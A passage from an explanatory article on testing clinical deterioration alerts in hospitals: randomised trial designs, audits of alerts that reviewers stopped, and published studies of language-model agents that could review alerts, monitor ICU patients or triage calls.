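Large trials can detect such differences. NEJM Journal Watch reports that CONCERN, the trial of ratings based on nurses' records, found death rates of 0.55% with the tool and 0.95% without it. Twenty hospitals like the invented one, which would produce 48,000 alerts a year between them, could run a stepped-wedge trial together. Such a trial needs more patients than the formula gives, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes and death rates can change during the rollout. But a health system extending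 a programme to ten more hospitals, as RWJBarnabas did, has to choose which ones start first anyway, and drawing lots would add almost no work.

### What one hospital can test

A single hospital can run the comparison that the published trials lack by sending alerts through a reviewer in randomly chosen weeks and straight to the ward in the others. Randomising weeks is easier for staff than randomising patients because they know what to expect on each shift. However, reviewers may teach ward staff habits that carry over into the other weeks, which would make the reviewers look less useful than they are.

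The main measure could be time to treatment. Suppose 60% of patients with correct alerts get treatment within three hours, and the hospital hopes to raise this to 75%. By the same formula, it needs about 150 correct alerts in each group. At 480 correct alerts a year across both groups, that takes roughly seven and a half months, or somewhat longer if results vary a lot from week to week. The hospital should measure time from when the tool sends the alert, and it must include correct alerts that the reviewer stopped. Otherwise a reviewer could improve the figures by stopping alerts about patients who are hard to treat quickly.

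Faster treatment doesn't always help patients, so this measure is most useful for conditions such as sepsis, where treatment works. The hospital should also count patients who got antibiotics they didn't need, since a reviewer who presses for treatment may increase unnecessary antibiotic use as well as speed up care.

*Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* suggests other measures that suit almost any ward, including time from alert to bedside reassessment, overnight response, duplicate alerts, and alerts with no record of how staff resolved them. A hospital can collect all of them in its first month.

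Auditing stopped alerts is essential. An efficient audit starts with the 800 patients in the example who deteriorated and looks up which of them had an alert that a reviewer stopped. A second clinician then judges whether the decision was reasonable given what was in the record at the time. This is more efficient than reading a random sample of stopped alerts. Only 48 of the 1,488 stopped alerts were correct, so a sample of 200 would contain about six of them. A smaller random sample is still useful for checking whether reviewers give reasons.

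The hospital can set a limit in advance on how many correct alerts reviewers stop. If they normally stop 10%, they stop about 12 of the 120 correct alerts in a typical quarter. They would stop 20 or more by chance in fewer than 1 in 50 quarters, so a count of 20 or more should prompt retraining or a pause in filtering.

These audits count an alert as false if staff treat the patient promptly enough to prevent deterioration, which makes the results harder to interpret. Reviewers should therefore record which alerts were followed by treatment so that the hospital can examine those cases separately.

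Hospitals can compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold without randomising them. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method at Stanford, with 22 months of data from four units. However, the method measures the combined effect of the alert and the response, so it can't isolate a reviewer's contribution.

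### Could AI agents do the job?

Software can already do much of the record reading needed to review alerts. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a language model to COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis tool. When COMPOSER's score is uncertain, the language model searches the clinical notes for signs and symptoms, and a calculator ranks the possible diagnoses. The system then sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. High scores trigger an alert without this check.

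In a six-week test on 754 emergency visits, positive predictive value rose from 25.1% to 58.2% and sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. A 20-bed department would have a false alarm about every six hours instead of every hour and a half. The invented reviewers raised positive predictive value by less and stopped a tenth of the correct alerts. Sepsis was common in the test (18% of visits), so a smaller share of alerts would be correct on an ordinary ward. The researchers measured accuracy but not patient outcomes.

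An AI agent can also decide what to look up. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested one on 500 blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from patients at home. It chose among 21 ways of searching the records and then rated each reading's urgency. It caught 23 of the 24 readings that the majority of a panel of physicians and nurse practitioners judged to be emergencies. The researchers also compared it with each clinician in turn, using the other panel members as the standard. In that comparison, it caught 97.5% of emergencies and the clinicians caught 60%.

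Each reading took the agent about a minute and a half and cost $0.34. At that price, reviewing the invented hospital's 2,400 alerts would cost about $800 a year, so the expense of night cover would no longer be a reason to leave alerts unreviewed.

These results warrant caution. The study included only 24 emergencies, so the agent's true sensitivity could be as low as 79%. The clinicians worked from prepared summaries, whereas the agent could search the full record. When the researchers ran the agent five times on the same readings, its rating changed for 17% of them. All the researchers were affiliated with AnsibleHealth, whose agent they tested. They used past data, so no patient's care depended on the ratings.

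Agents can also monitor patients continuously. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, replayed intensive care records hour by hour to a system that keeps a record of each patient's course and its own earlier alerts. It anticipated 78.7% of 61 major treatments, such as starting a ventilator, with 271 alerts. The same language model without that design anticipated 41% with 876 alerts. Intensive care physicians judged the timing appropriate in 82.6% of their assessments. No clinician had to respond to the alerts in this replay, so the study can't show whether staff would act on them. Yang and colleagues present the system as an assistant for clinicians to supervise.

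According to Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, an AI voice agent piloted at the institute cut the share of patients' calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, and the institute is extending it to all eight of its sites. To judge safety as well as workload, a hospital would have to check what happened to the callers who didn't go straight to a nurse, as it would audit stopped alerts.

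Part of the specialist's work can be automated too. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a language model that fills in sepsis quality reports at UC San Diego Health, a task with 63 steps that staff traditionally do by hand. Agreement was lower on questions that required interpreting the notes, such as whether the patient had an infection (86.4%) or severe sepsis (88.4%). A specialist could use such a system to confirm cases within days and check a sample by hand. But because the model makes errors on these questions in more than one case in ten, an apparent small change in a tool's accuracy could come from the auditing model's mistakes.

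Remote reviewers who only read records and forward alerts are the easiest to replace with an AI agent, so a hospital should hesitate before creating permanent posts for them. Someone still has to examine the patient, persuade a busy physician and start treatment. A rapid response nurse who gets alerts from an agent could do all three, and would have more time for them.

The specialist's job would change more than it would shrink, because the agent also needs a threshold, local validation and monitoring. One faulty update could make the agent stop correct alerts at every hospital that uses it, whereas a tired nurse's mistakes affect one shift. The specialist should therefore check the alerts the agent stopped against what happened to the patients, rather than have the same model review its own decisions.

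A hospital that already has reviewers can test an AI agent as their replacement by running it silently beside them for several months. A senior clinician who doesn't know which decision came from the agent can judge the cases where the agent and the reviewers disagreed. If the agent does better, it could take over the night shift first, with a nurse on call who can still review alerts by hand when the system is down.
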